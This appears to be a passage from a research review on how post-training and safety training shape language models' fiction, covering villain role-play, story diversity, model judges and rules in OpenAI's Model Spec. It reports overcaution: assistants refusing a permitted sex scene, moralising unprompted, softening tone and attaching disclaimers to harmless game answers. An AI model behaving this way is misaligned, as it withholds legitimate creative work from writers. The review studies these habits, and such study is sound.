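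Developers can use the same method to make a model's writing less gloomy. Peng and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-2 only on negative reviews, then used a sentiment classifier to penalise negative text. The share of continuations that crowd workers called negative fell from 76 to 42 per cent.

OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) showed that values training needs little data. The researchers wrote 80 questions and answers, each 40 to 340 words long, that expressed chosen positions on sensitive subjects such as violence, health and politics. They trained GPT-3 models of several sizes on this set. Human raters scored the models' answers to 40 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5 for how well they matched the intended positions. The trained models scored highest, and the effect grew with model size.

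That experiment did not involve fiction. One of its positions was to oppose violence and encourage people to seek help from the authorities. This is sensible advice for a user, but most thrillers would have little plot if their characters followed it. It is unknown whether a model that had learned this position would apply it to characters. The design is still useful because OpenAI also trained control models on a dataset of similar size and writing style that did not express the values. Comparing the two sets of models separates the effect of the values from the effect of training on 80 polite answers. Hardly any researchers studying fiction have made such a comparison.

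### Side effects of training on survey answers

A control of this kind matters because training can damage stories without teaching any values. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a model on questions from *Family Feud*, an American game show in which contestants guess how 100 people answered a survey. When asked what people read besides books, for example, 49 of the 100 said magazines and 43 said newspapers. The training was meant to make the model give each answer as often as people do. The research is about matching the spread of human values and opinions, but this experiment used short answers to trivia.

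The starting model was the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. The paper calls it the base model, but this report uses that term differently. Jo sampled 100 answers from the trained model to each of eight unrelated requests, including "Tell me a short story" and "Tell me a joke", and compared them with the original model's answers.

The new model broke off about one story in three before the end. Its stories also became more alike, with more of them about a girl in a village. Its jokes became more varied. The original model told mainly one joke, about a librarian, Pavlov's dogs and Schrödinger's cat, while the new one started many different jokes, asking why a scarecrow had won an award or what a can opener says when it gets tired. It consistently left out the punchline, but a measure of variety would still score its jokes higher than the original's.

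Jo suggests that the model had learned to end its answers early because the survey answers were only a few words long. That would explain the unfinished stories and missing punchlines, but it doesn't obviously explain the girl in the village. Jo gives no figures for how often she appeared.

A second model was trained on about 1,500 multiple-choice questions about political opinions. This data had much more to do with values than the first model's did, yet Jo saw no difference between the second model's free-form answers and the original model's. The second model had only learned to choose a letter, so there was little to carry over into a story. In this pair of experiments, the form of the training answers affected fiction more than the opinions in them did. Both experiments used one very small model, and Jo judged the stories by reading them, without a systematic measure.

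### Heroes, egoists and villains

If safety training does carry over to fiction, portrayals of villains should suffer most, since a convincing villain lies, threatens and manipulates. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had 18 versions of leading 2025 models play 800 characters from existing fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. Jean Valjean of *Les Misérables* was classed as a moral paragon, for instance, and Joffrey, the sadistic boy king of *A Song of Ice and Fire*, as a villain. The researchers told each model that it was an expert actor and gave it the character's profile and a scene to continue.

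A model judge listed each point at which the performance departed from the character and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score for fidelity was

> S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × M + 0.15 × T

where *D* is the sum of the severities, *M* is the highest single one, and *T* is the number of turns the character speaks. A character with two faults, of severity 2 and 3, who speaks six times would score 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1. The last term compensates for the greater chance of error in a longer scene.

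| Moral level | Mean fidelity | Change from the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 | – |
| Flawed but good characters | 3.14 | −0.07 |
| Egoists | 2.71 | −0.43 |
| Villains | 2.62 | −0.09 |

The pattern held whether the prompt used "you are" or "you are playing" to assign the character, and whether or not the model reasoned before answering, so the decline itself looks fairly robust. Yi and colleagues attribute it to safety alignment, but their evidence for that cause is much weaker.

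The study tested only finished assistants, not base models, so the results cannot show whether post-training made the villains worse or whether language models write villains badly from the start. A manipulative character is harder to write than a virtuous one like Valjean, who can say what he thinks. The manipulator has to want one thing and say another, turn after turn, and keep the plan consistent. A base model might well do this badly too.

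One rival explanation, that villains are hard because they are rare in the books that models learn from, fails because the largest drop comes at the egoists, who are common. Villains make up only 2.6 per cent of the larger collection from which Yi and colleagues drew their test, but egoists make up 27.5 per cent, slightly more than the paragons.

Safety training does not easily explain that drop. The egoists in this study are selfish and often manipulative, but not necessarily malevolent. Villains actively try to harm people, which is mostly what safety training targets, yet the score fell only another 0.09 points from egoists to villains. If post-training is the cause, training to be helpful seems a more likely explanation than training to avoid harm, because an assistant learns to put someone else's wishes first, which an egoist never does. This would fit the idea that a model's trained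 persona carries over into the characters it plays.

The results for individual traits are mixed as well. On average, negative traits had a penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.23 for neutral and 3.16 for positive ones. (A higher penalty means a worse performance.) "Hypocritical", "deceitful" and "selfish" were the worst among the villains' negative traits, as Yi and colleagues expected. But look at how the most common traits did among villains:

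| Trait | Penalty among villains |
|---|---|
| Loyal | 3.74 |
| Selfish | 3.52 |
| Ambitious | 3.51 |
| Manipulative | 3.39 |
| Cruel | 3.33 |
| Arrogant | 3.33 |

Loyal villains received a higher penalty than cruel ones, even though no safety policy discourages loyalty. Only 23 villains were loyal, but loyalty also had a penalty of 3.43 among the moral paragons, 110 of whom were loyal. That is higher than the penalty for cruelty among villains. Perhaps models have difficulty with characters who combine conflicting qualities. Each penalty applies to the whole character, so it is weak evidence of which trait caused it.

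Yi and colleagues also point to Anthropic's Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training and ranked low for villains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came tenth of the 18 models and Claude Opus 4.1 came sixteenth. But the two models below Opus, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-Max, have no such reputation. Qwen3-Max's score also fell the most between flawed heroes and egoists, by 0.65, while the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Tencent's Hunyuan both fell by 0.48. Yi and colleagues did not measure how much safety training each model received, so the ranking cannot show that more safety training makes a model worse at villains.

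The scoring adds further doubt. Four extra turns add 0.6 points, about the same as the whole gap between paragons and villains, so scores for different moral levels are comparable only if characters at each level speak about equally often. Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the characters' moral levels and was also one of the models tested, with the highest score for paragons. The judge was a language model too, and may be biased about how a villain should talk.

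Two models wrote a scene in which two scheming fantasy rulers meet outside a tower and try to outwit each other. Zhipu's GLM-4.6, the best model for villains, wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults, shoving and threats. Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training penalises deceptive language more than plain aggression, which would leave a model with openly aggressive villains rather than gentle ones. That conflicts with the fall in narrated conflict across the training stages of Olmo 3, but one scene from each of two models is hardly enough evidence to choose between these accounts.

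### What happens when a model practises villainy

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, changed the training data, which the comparison of finished assistants could not do. They started with Llama 3 8B and a collection of role-play dialogues with 95 characters, 21 of whom they marked as villains, including Hannibal Lecter and the computer HAL 9000. They trained six versions of the model on about 25,000 dialogues each. The share of dialogues in which villains spoke rose from zero for the first version to 50 per cent for the sixth, in steps of 10 percentage points.

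As the share of villains rose, the models got better at matching a character's knowledge and style and at responding as a hostile character would in a group. Their scores on two safety tests, for offensiveness and for bias, fell consistently. Both tests use multiple-choice questions about what is acceptable, so they measure the model's judgement rather than how harmful its writing is. Some of the role-play gain may simply come from practice with villains, because one of the role-play measures is about negative characters.

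This shows that training a model to play villains lowers its safety scores. Another part of the same study comes closer to the question that matters for fiction, whether safety training makes a model worse at playing villains. Tang and colleagues built a role-playing model that first writes two numbers, one for how well its reply should fit the character and one for how safe it should be, and then writes the reply. For an extra round of safety training, the model wrote 20 replies for each of 4,886 exchanges connected with the villains, and the researchers added to the training data only the replies that a separate reward model rated as safe enough. The table compares the model before and after this extra round, in versions built on Llama 3 8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo. Higher scores are better.

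| Measure | Llama: before | Llama: after | Mistral: before | Mistral: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (average of two tests) | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Character's knowledge | 0.757 | 0.808 | 0.863 | 0.804 |
| Character's style | 0.644 | 0.598 | 0.725 | 0.690 |
| Hostile social responses | 0.396 | 0.376 | 0.551 | 0.503 |

Safety scores rose in both versions, while scores for style and hostile responses fell by a modest 2 to 5 points. The models before and after differ mainly by one round of safety training, so this is better causal evidence than anything in *Too Good to be Bad*. However, the tests measure role-play rather than finished stories, and the researchers aimed this safety training specifically at villains, whereas a vendor's safety data consists mostly of ordinary requests.

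A difference of a few points can be noticeable in the replies. When a user asks the Joker, Batman's enemy, whether he draws the line anywhere, he scoffs at the idea in a version with ordinary fine-tuning, but says he won't hurt children in the version with the extra round of safety training. Tang and colleagues consider this consistent with the character, though many readers of Batman would say that a code of honour doesn't suit him. Still, three graduate students who ranked conversations with five villains placed this model's role-play about level with that of models trained by the other methods.

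Safety and characterisation do not always conflict. In the paper's opening example, a Joker who explains why he enjoys chaos is both safer and more interesting than one who gives a player detailed instructions for making a bomb. The conflict is mostly over menace, deceit and cruelty, which a story often needs, because it can nearly always do without working instructions.

### Refusals, lessons and happy endings

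Writers who use assistants complain about more than villains. For *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models*, Chakrabarty, Padmakumar and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 emerging writers with formal training in creative writing, who wrote 30 stories with help from GPT-3.5. The model is now several generations old, but the study is a useful record of how an early assistant responded when people who knew what they wanted tried to steer it away from its default output.

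The model refused some requests outright. When one writer asked for more detail about a sexual encounter between two characters, it declined, saying that its answers had to suit a general audience. Another writer asked for a description of the apartment of a "man-hating feminist lesbian artist". The model objected to the stereotype and offered an interior with colourful tapestries instead.

More often the model wrote the scene but softened it. In one story an alligator attacked someone and then looked sad, and the heroine realised that alligators were not monsters. The writer asked for alligators that were "unreadable and neutral". Another writer rejected a scene about a group of artists because its outcome was too moralistic and optimistic, and asked for something cynical. Several complained that the endings always came with a lesson, and one said the model confused a satisfying ending with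 a happy one with everything tied up.

Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that safety measures may be hindering writing about darker subjects. This is very likely right for the refused sex scene, because the refusal cited the rule. The alligator's remorse is harder to attribute to safety measures, since an animal with no feelings about its victim breaks no safety rule. Raters may have preferred warm endings, the example stories may have had them, or the model may have written as a kindly assistant would. GPT-3.5's training combined all of these influences, and the study included no version of the model without them.

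A small study of a much newer model also suggests that safety rules may not be the cause. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, Li, Qu and Chang (2026) held 24 writing sessions with a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each session combined one of four forms, such as a folktale or a poem, with one of six subjects. Three subjects were dark (a serial killer, a narcissist and a virus) and three were harmless, such as making breakfast. During each session, the researchers told the model to have the hero realise that lying was the only way to save the day. They then looked for unrequested moral commentary.

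The three researchers judged by majority vote that the model moralised in 6 of the 24 sessions. Five of these were about harmless subjects and one was about a dark subject. With so few sessions, the difference could be due to chance, and the researchers agreed only moderately on what counted as moralising. But if the model were reacting to dangerous content, it should have moralised more about dark subjects. Li, Qu and Chang suggest that the model wrote more cautiously and briefly about dark subjects, which left less room for commentary. A general habit of offering guidance would also fit the results.

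The paper reports that the model softened the tone in 5 sessions, 3 of them involving folktales. The test asked the model to rewrite a character's dialogue as slang, so a refusal to leave the register of a folktale would count as tone policing even if the model was only trying to keep the style consistent. The paper describes these habits as frequent by-products of safety alignment, but it tested one finished model without an earlier version for comparison, so it cannot show whether alignment caused them.

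Counting refusals would miss most of these habits. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) includes a model's answer to a question about how to obliterate a city in a strategy board game. The model judge classed it as a normal answer, not a refusal. The answer gives some strategy, but it begins with a statement that the urban destruction in the question calls for a careful response, and later includes a warning that such actions in a game might violate policies on promoting violence. The equivalent in a story would be a battle scene with a disclaimer attached.

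Refusals may be the most uniform text a model produces. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72 per cent of the 144 refusals that GPT-4o gave without explanation were identical. Newer models give more varied reasons. Including refusals in a set of stories can therefore lower or raise the measured variety, depending on the model's age, so anyone comparing models has to decide how to score them.

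### What OpenAI's written rules allow

Complaints from 2023 also concern rules that have since changed. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* shows that the first version of the Model Spec, from May 2024, had a simple rule against responding with content that is not safe for work. Its default behaviours included encouraging fairness and kindness, which is a good default for an assistant but not for every narrator.

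The next major version was more permissive. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a commitment to people's freedom to create with AI "without arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails to reduce the risk of real harm. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, summarises the categories that replaced the simple rule:

| Category | What it covers | What the model may do |
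|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | Nothing, including reworking a user's own text |
| Restricted | Hazardous information and sensitive personal data | Rework text that the user supplies |
| Sensitive | Material such as erotica and gore | Write it in appropriate contexts, and rework a user's text |

Under this scheme a thriller can have a bomb-maker and a bloody explosion but presumably not a usable bomb recipe, which is close to the distinction between the two Jokers. Whether a model would write the more explicit sex scene that GPT-3.5 refused would now depend on the context. So a study of refusals measures a vendor's policy at one date as much as any lasting effect of safety training, and its results can go out of date even if training methods stay the same.

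Even when the Model Spec permits a kind of fiction, a model might not write it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document the company's formal framework for how models behave, but a model still has to learn it. In OpenAI's compliance tests, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. These scores cover the whole document, from honesty to sensitive situations, so compliance on fiction could be higher or lower. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) also describes separate usage policies and safety protocols that apply alongside it.

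More importantly for writers, most of the complaints were about what models write by default, and rules of this kind only set what they are allowed to write. No rule required the alligator to be sorry, for example. A vendor could allow every kind of dark material and still sell a model that ends each story with a lesson, because permitting a cynical ending does not make the model more likely to write one.

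### Separating safety training from the rest

The main obstacle to a firmer answer is that comparing a finished assistant with its base model measures the combined effect of instruction tuning, preference optimisation, safety training and values training. For example, *Creativity Has Left the Chat: The Price of Debiasing Language Models* (Mohammadi, 2024) attributes a loss of variety to RLHF, which it describes as a way to reduce bias and toxic content.

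Mohammadi compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 1. In one experiment, each model invented 100 customers with names, ages and personalities, and wrote their reviews of a coffee machine connected to a smartwatch. In another, each model continued the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. In the last, which is closest to fiction, Mohammadi generated 100 continuations of a sentence about Steve, the chief executive of a startup, and measured how evenly the model spread its probability over the five most likely next tokens.

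The chat model was less varied in all three experiments. Its passages about Grace Hopper, a pioneer of computing, fell into a few distinct clusters, and when Mohammadi deliberately pushed the model off its usual wording, it returned to that wording. These are good demonstrations of convergence. But the chat model had also been through instruction tuning, which by itself removed about half of the base model's story variety in the Olmo 3 checkpoints that Karouzos and colleagues tested. The experiments therefore measure the loss of variety from all of post-training, and they don't show how much of it came from debiasing.

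Open checkpoints let researchers isolate the effects of instruction tuning and DPO, but not of safety training. Olmo 3 had no separate safety stage, so there are no checkpoints from just before and just after safety training to compare. None of the studies discussed here compares stories from two models that differ only in their safety data. Tang and colleagues came closest, but they studied role-play.

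Olmo 3's public data makes the experiment feasible, however. A researcher could repeat the post-training after replacing the safety examples in the instruction and preference data with harmless ones of the same length and format. The replacements would serve the same purpose as OpenAI's control models of 2021. If the safety examples were simply removed, the two models would also differ in how many short, polite answers they were trained on, and Jo's unfinished jokes show that a change in format alone can affect what a model writes.

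Values training is easier to isolate because the method of Maiya and colleagues is open. Requesting the same set of stories from all eleven of their personas and from the model those personas were trained from would show how much a trained character affects the fiction it writes. The set should include harmless subjects such as making breakfast, where a penalty on harmful content would rarely apply.

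## What human readers and model judges say about the writing

Most of the studies so far measured stories with software, and only a few had people read them. Software can detect that a tuned model's stories are alike, or that they move too evenly from one subject to the next, but readers may enjoy each story anyway. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had people compare a base model's poems with those of two tuned versions, and which model won depended on the question people were asked.

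### Original poems and pleasant poems

West and Potts compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model with two tuned versions, Meta's own and Tülu 3. Each model wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. For each topic, crowd workers judged five poems from each model, two at a time, in separate contests for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. West and Potts used 60 comparisons per contest, or 720 in all, to rank the 15 poems and record which model had written the top one.

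| Contests won | Base | Meta's tuned version | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pleasantness | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Preference | 1 | 1 | 2 |

One of the base model's coffee poems begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine" and then describes the drinker's synapses. The examples from the two tuned models both mention aroma and morning.

People's preference rankings of the poems had an average correlation of 0.34 with their pleasantness rankings and −0.08 with their originality rankings. So people recognised the base model's originality but did not tend to prefer more original poems. West and Potts suggest that tuned models write pleasant poems because developers train them on people's preferences. Typicality bias would have a similar effect.

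The sample is small, with 60 poems that each appeared in about eight comparisons per contest. If the three models were equally good, the base model would win all four originality contests by luck one time in 81, so that result is probably real. But it would win none of the four pleasantness contests about one time in five, so that result could be luck. Its poems' median preference rank, 10.5 out of 15, is better evidence that people disliked them.

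The contest format also suits a model with uneven output, because only the best of five poems has to be good. West and Potts chose it because people usually judge art by its best examples. But a user who asks for one poem gets a typical one, and the base model's typical poem did badly. The researchers also kept sampling until each model had produced 20 poems of the right length, so the base model's failed attempts did not count against it.

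In a simpler test of unpredictability from the same paper, West and Potts asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The tuned models gave 7 far more often than the base model did. Seven was also the base model's most common answer, so tuning seems to have strengthened an existing tendency, as in the experiments with metaphors and die rolls.

### Variety among usable stories

If most of a base model's output is poor, its extra variety may be of little use. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore proposed a measure called effective semantic diversity, which counts only differences between outputs that are good enough to use. In its simplest form,

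> effective diversity = number of different usable outputs / number of outputs

Suppose a base model and a tuned model each write ten stories. The base model's stories all have different plots, but eight of them break off or turn into something else. The tuned model finishes all ten but uses only four plots.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Different plots | 10 | 4 |
| Usable stories | 2 | 10 |
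| Different plots among usable stories | 2 | 4 |
| Effective diversity | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The base model is more varied overall, but the tuned model gives the user twice as many different stories worth reading.

This form suits computer programs, which either run or fail. For stories, Shypula and colleagues replaced the quality bar with graded scores from a model judge, GPT-4.1 mini. Each pair of stories, A and B, receives the score

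> quality(A) × quality(B) × (1 − similarity(A, B))

All the values lie between 0 and 1, and the model's effective diversity is the average over pairs. The researchers applied this measure to 100 prompts from the Reddit writing forum, using base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The table gives the size of each change in standard deviations. Anything above 0.8 counts as large.

| Comparison | Quality | Diversity, ignoring quality | Effective diversity |
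|---|---|---|---|
| From base to tuned models | +2.02 | −3.60 | +1.50 |
| From instruction tuning to preference training | +2.36 | −2.39 | +1.54 |

This is the strongest evidence in favour of post-training, but it is consistent with the finding that tuned models' stories are more alike. The middle column shows the same loss of variety that other researchers measured. Effective diversity rose because the gain in quality outweighed that loss.

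Quality enters the formula twice, so it strongly affects the score. If a base model's stories average 0.4 for quality and a tuned model's average 0.8, the tuned model's pairs get four times the weight (0.64 against 0.16). The tuned model would score higher even if its stories differed from one another only a third as much as the base model's.

A writer who is happy to throw away bad drafts might still prefer the base model. In the example above, its two usable stories have different plots, and about 50 requests would produce ten usable stories, perhaps with ten plots. The tuned model's ten usable stories have only four plots. Shypula and colleagues compared programs that ran and found more duplicates among those from preference-trained models than among those from instruction-tuned models. They did not make the same comparison for usable stories. Peeperkorn and colleagues came closer to doing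 so by using human-written openings to keep base models on task, and they found that tuning still reduced variety.

### Do different models tell the same story?

Most measures of variety compare a model's stories only with one another. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, also compared them with stories by people and by other models. They took 44 prompts from Reddit and chose human stories of 200 to 300 words with at least 100 upvotes. They paired human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so the writers had little chance to react to one another. Ten models each wrote two stories per prompt.

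The researchers showed people a reference story and two others for the same prompt, and asked which of the two had the more similar narrative. Two people judged each of 100 such sets and agreed 86 per cent of the time. In 64 of the sets, the answer could show whether models resemble one another:

| Reference story by | Choice between | More similar story | Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Another person and a model | The model's, 73% | 11 |
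| A model | A person and a different model | The different model's, 91% | 28 |
| A model | A person and the same model | The same model's, 100% | 7 |
| A model | The same model and a different one | The same model's, 89% | 18 |

In a larger test, GPT-5 reduced each story to its themes, actions and outcomes, and software compared the results. This method agreed with the human judgements 82 per cent of the time. Across 53,240 sets of stories, a model's story was closer to a human one than to another model's only 9 to 17 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

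The first row of the table suggests, surprisingly, that a person's story usually resembles a model's story more than another person's. The full automatic comparison gave a similar result, with the other person's story closer only 31 per cent of the time. D K and Hatzel explain this by saying that the largest models converge on a generic, average narrative. Such a narrative would be closer to most people's stories than those stories are to one another. The smaller Olmo 3 models had not converged in this way. When the only models in the comparison were 7-billion-parameter Olmo checkpoints, a person's story was as likely to be closer to another person's as to a model's.

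The comparison is partly unfair to the models, because each model wrote both of its stories for a prompt, while the human stories came from different people. One person writing twice from the same prompt might also repeat themselves. But this can't explain why different models resembled one another.

D K and Hatzel left the Olmo 3 base model out of their study because its stories were incoherent and ran past the word limit. Of the models they included, the instruction-tuned Olmo checkpoint repeated itself least, and DPO made its stories more alike. Without the base model, we can't tell how much variety instruction tuning had already removed.

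D K and Hatzel then tried to make the stories more varied. They showed each model all the earlier stories for a prompt, including those by other models, and told it to write one as different as possible. The models repeated themselves less, but their stories still resembled one another far more than they resembled human stories. Changing top-p had no consistent effect. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 helped only the instruction-tuned Olmo checkpoint, whose stories still rarely came closer to the human ones. Zhang and colleagues had much more success with prompting, but they measured how much a model's answers differed from each other, and a model's stories can vary widely while remaining unlike what most people write.

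A shared prompt makes stories alike no matter who writes them, and some studies do not account for this. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined a well-known paper in which a similarity above 0.8 was treated as a sign of convergence. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers to the same prompt passed that threshold even when the answers expressed different ideas. Some convergence remained under their stricter comparison. They also found that metaphors about time, the earlier paper's main example, were among the least varied of the topics they tried, so the river and thief metaphors make convergence look worse than it usually is.

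Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, tried to separate the prompt's effect from the models' habits using 51,240 stories by five models. Each story was coded for 213 features, such as the narrator's position and the way the plot resolves. Stories by different models for the same prompt were about 41 per cent closer to each other than stories for similar but different prompts. Excluding the features most closely related to each prompt hardly changed this figure, but that removed only about two of the 213. The result may simply mean that all five models followed their prompts, as people might have done too. D K and Hatzel's test is more informative because it includes human stories written for the same prompts.

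### How far to trust a model judge

Shypula and colleagues relied on a model to score quality, so their result depends on whether such scores match readers' opinions. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) found that the two often differ, in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. People and a model judge rated 100 stories from the Reddit forum and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 11 qualities from 1 to 5. They were not told who had written the stories.

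| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

People found the human and AI stories about equally good on most qualities, although they rated the AI stories higher for elaboration and authenticity. The model judge rated the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities. It gave every AI story full marks for creativity, so it could not have ranked the five models on that quality. On the human stories, its ratings for surprise had almost no correlation with people's (0.01). The highest correlation was 0.31, for elaboration, which depends partly on length and detail.

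The study used only one judge, an open model, and others may do better. Model judges seem poor at recognising a surprise but fairly good at recognising a repeated plot. When D K and Hatzel asked GPT-5 which of two stories had the more similar plot, it agreed with people 81 per cent of the time, almost as often as people agreed with one another.

A bias towards AI prose would also inflate Shypula and colleagues' quality scores for tuned models, and the formula would then multiply the error. The direction of their result is probably still right, because many base-model outputs are not finished stories, but the size of the gain is much less certain.

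Another worry is that if post-training makes a model's stories predictable, it may also lead the model to favour predictable stories when it acts as a judge. A developer who used that judge would then have no reason to notice the problem. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr. Every checkpoint, from base model to finished assistant, wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts and judged pairs of stories written by the other family.

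To measure predictability, they gave each story to the other family's base model and calculated

> surprise = average of −log(probability of each token)

With OLMo 2, surprise was 9.2 per cent lower than in the base model after instruction tuning and 7.0 per cent lower after DPO. With Zephyr, it was 24.9 per cent lower after instruction tuning and 24.0 per cent lower after DPO. Nearly all of the change therefore came from instruction tuning.

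Training barely changed how the same models judged stories. When they were asked which of two stories was better, the estimated shift towards the more predictable one was less than one percentage point for every model. With only ten prompts, the data cannot rule out a shift of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

The word "creative" caused a different problem. Nik Khah and Bahreini paired each of 60 stories with a copy whose words were in random order, and asked each judge to choose between the two. The table shows how often each judge picked the intact story.

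| Judge | "More creative" | "Better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo 2 after instruction tuning | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo 2 after DPO | 47% | 98% |
| Zephyr base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr after instruction tuning | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr after DPO | 40% | 98% |

After instruction tuning, Zephyr chose the scrambled text 87 per cent of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", a description that fits scrambled text. The other tuned judges mostly chose whichever text came first. No judge reliably detected that a story answered a different prompt, even when asked which story was better. When asked about creativity, tuned judges also favoured longer stories more strongly than the base models did.

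These models are small and several generations old, and a judge like GPT-5 would very likely recognise scrambled text. But the test shows that a judge can give confident answers about creativity that have nothing to do with the story. The test is easy to run, so researchers who use a judge could try it first with their own wording.

### Is less predictable writing better?

To test whether judges punish unpredictable stories unfairly, Nik Khah and Bahreini needed pairs of equally good stories that differed only in predictability, but they could not produce them. When they asked the finished Zephyr model for a story it would consider improbable, the results were no less predictable than its ordinary stories. Raising the temperature to 1.3 made the stories less predictable but also less coherent. The two researchers scored four high-temperature stories and four ordinary ones for coherence without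 knowing which were which. The high-temperature stories scored 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5, while the ordinary stories all scored 5. One high-temperature story contradicted itself by describing a river on a map and then treating the river as missing from that map.

Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, took a more favourable view of unpredictability. Sui gave 28 models the beginnings of stories from *The New Yorker* and from writing workshops, and had each model write the next sentence. Sui then used the model's predictions to measure how surprising its sentence and the author's were. The author's was two to four times as surprising. Part of this gap is automatic because a model writes text to which it assigns high probability, but Sui also found a gap using measures that correct for this.

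Tuning widened the gap in most model families. On the *New Yorker* stories, the ratio rose from 2.15 to 2.99 for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and from 2.21 to 3.90 for the smallest Gemma 3, but barely changed for Llama 3.1 8B, from 2.17 to 2.13. Llama was also the exception when Li and colleagues measured variance in style on the same magazine's stories. This suggests that some vendors' post-training narrows prose much less than others'.

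Sui then scored the passages with a model trained on expert writers' preferences. More surprising passages tended to score higher, but the correlations were tiny, averaging 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for model text. In about a third of the tests, scores peaked at a fairly high level of surprise and then fell. This may partly explain why the two studies disagree, since raising Zephyr's temperature could have made its text more surprising than the level at which scores peak.

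The ratings that Tutone and colleagues collected from people show the opposite pattern. Stories that were less predictable to a base model received slightly lower ratings on almost every quality, with a correlation of −0.23 for effectiveness. All of these relationships are weak, so a story's average surprise score is a poor guide to whether it is good. The score also measures how improbable the tokens are rather than how surprising the plot is, so an odd adjective raises it as much as an equally improbable word that reveals the murderer.

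### What training on books brings back

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) provides some evidence that tuned models that write in a way experts dislike have not lost the ability to write otherwise. Chakrabarty and Dhillon recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 samples of the author's work and a detailed description of what the passage should contain.

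The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut each book into excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the copy to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. Three of the expert writers and five general readers judged each pair of passages without knowing which one a human had written, and the majority decided. The table shows how often each group preferred the AI passage for writing quality.

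| AI passage | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 17% | 56% |
| GPT-4o trained on the author's books | 62% | 69% |

GPT-4o had already been through all of OpenAI's post-training, so that training had made prose of this quality unlikely in response to a prompt, even one with 20 good examples, but still possible with further training. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) found the same reversal among expert readers. Its 516 general readers already preferred the prompted models' writing to the human writers', and preferred the retrained models' writing by a wider margin. An AI detector flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages but only 3 per cent of the retrained models' passages, which also contained fewer clichés. Imitations were not noticeably better for authors with more published text. That fits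 the idea that retraining mainly changed how the models tend to write, since a skill learned from scratch should improve with more data.

The evidence for recovery is limited because neither study tested a base model. The experts may have liked what the books added rather than abilities that post-training had hidden. *StoryScope* (2026) cites evidence that training on literary texts also makes models reproduce memorised passages. Chakrabarty and Dhillon checked that the new passages did not copy the original they were imitating, but this check did not cover the rest of the author's work. The retrained models were also trained on whole books, while the human writers worked from the 20 samples and whatever they had read before. A model trained on one author may also write better without writing more varied stories. The method of Sahu and colleagues gives better evidence that variety can be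 recovered, because it drew on the base model's own word choices and added no new books.

The two groups of readers differed most over the prompted models' writing, which experts rejected and general readers slightly preferred. General readers tended to praise passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One complained about the long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them. Experts wrote more about the narrator's voice and particular images, and they agreed with each other far more often than general readers did. But one expert, after learning that they had chosen AI passages, worried that they had favored easy reading over unusual writing. Crowd workers showed much the same preference when choosing between the poems.

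### Which findings contradict each other

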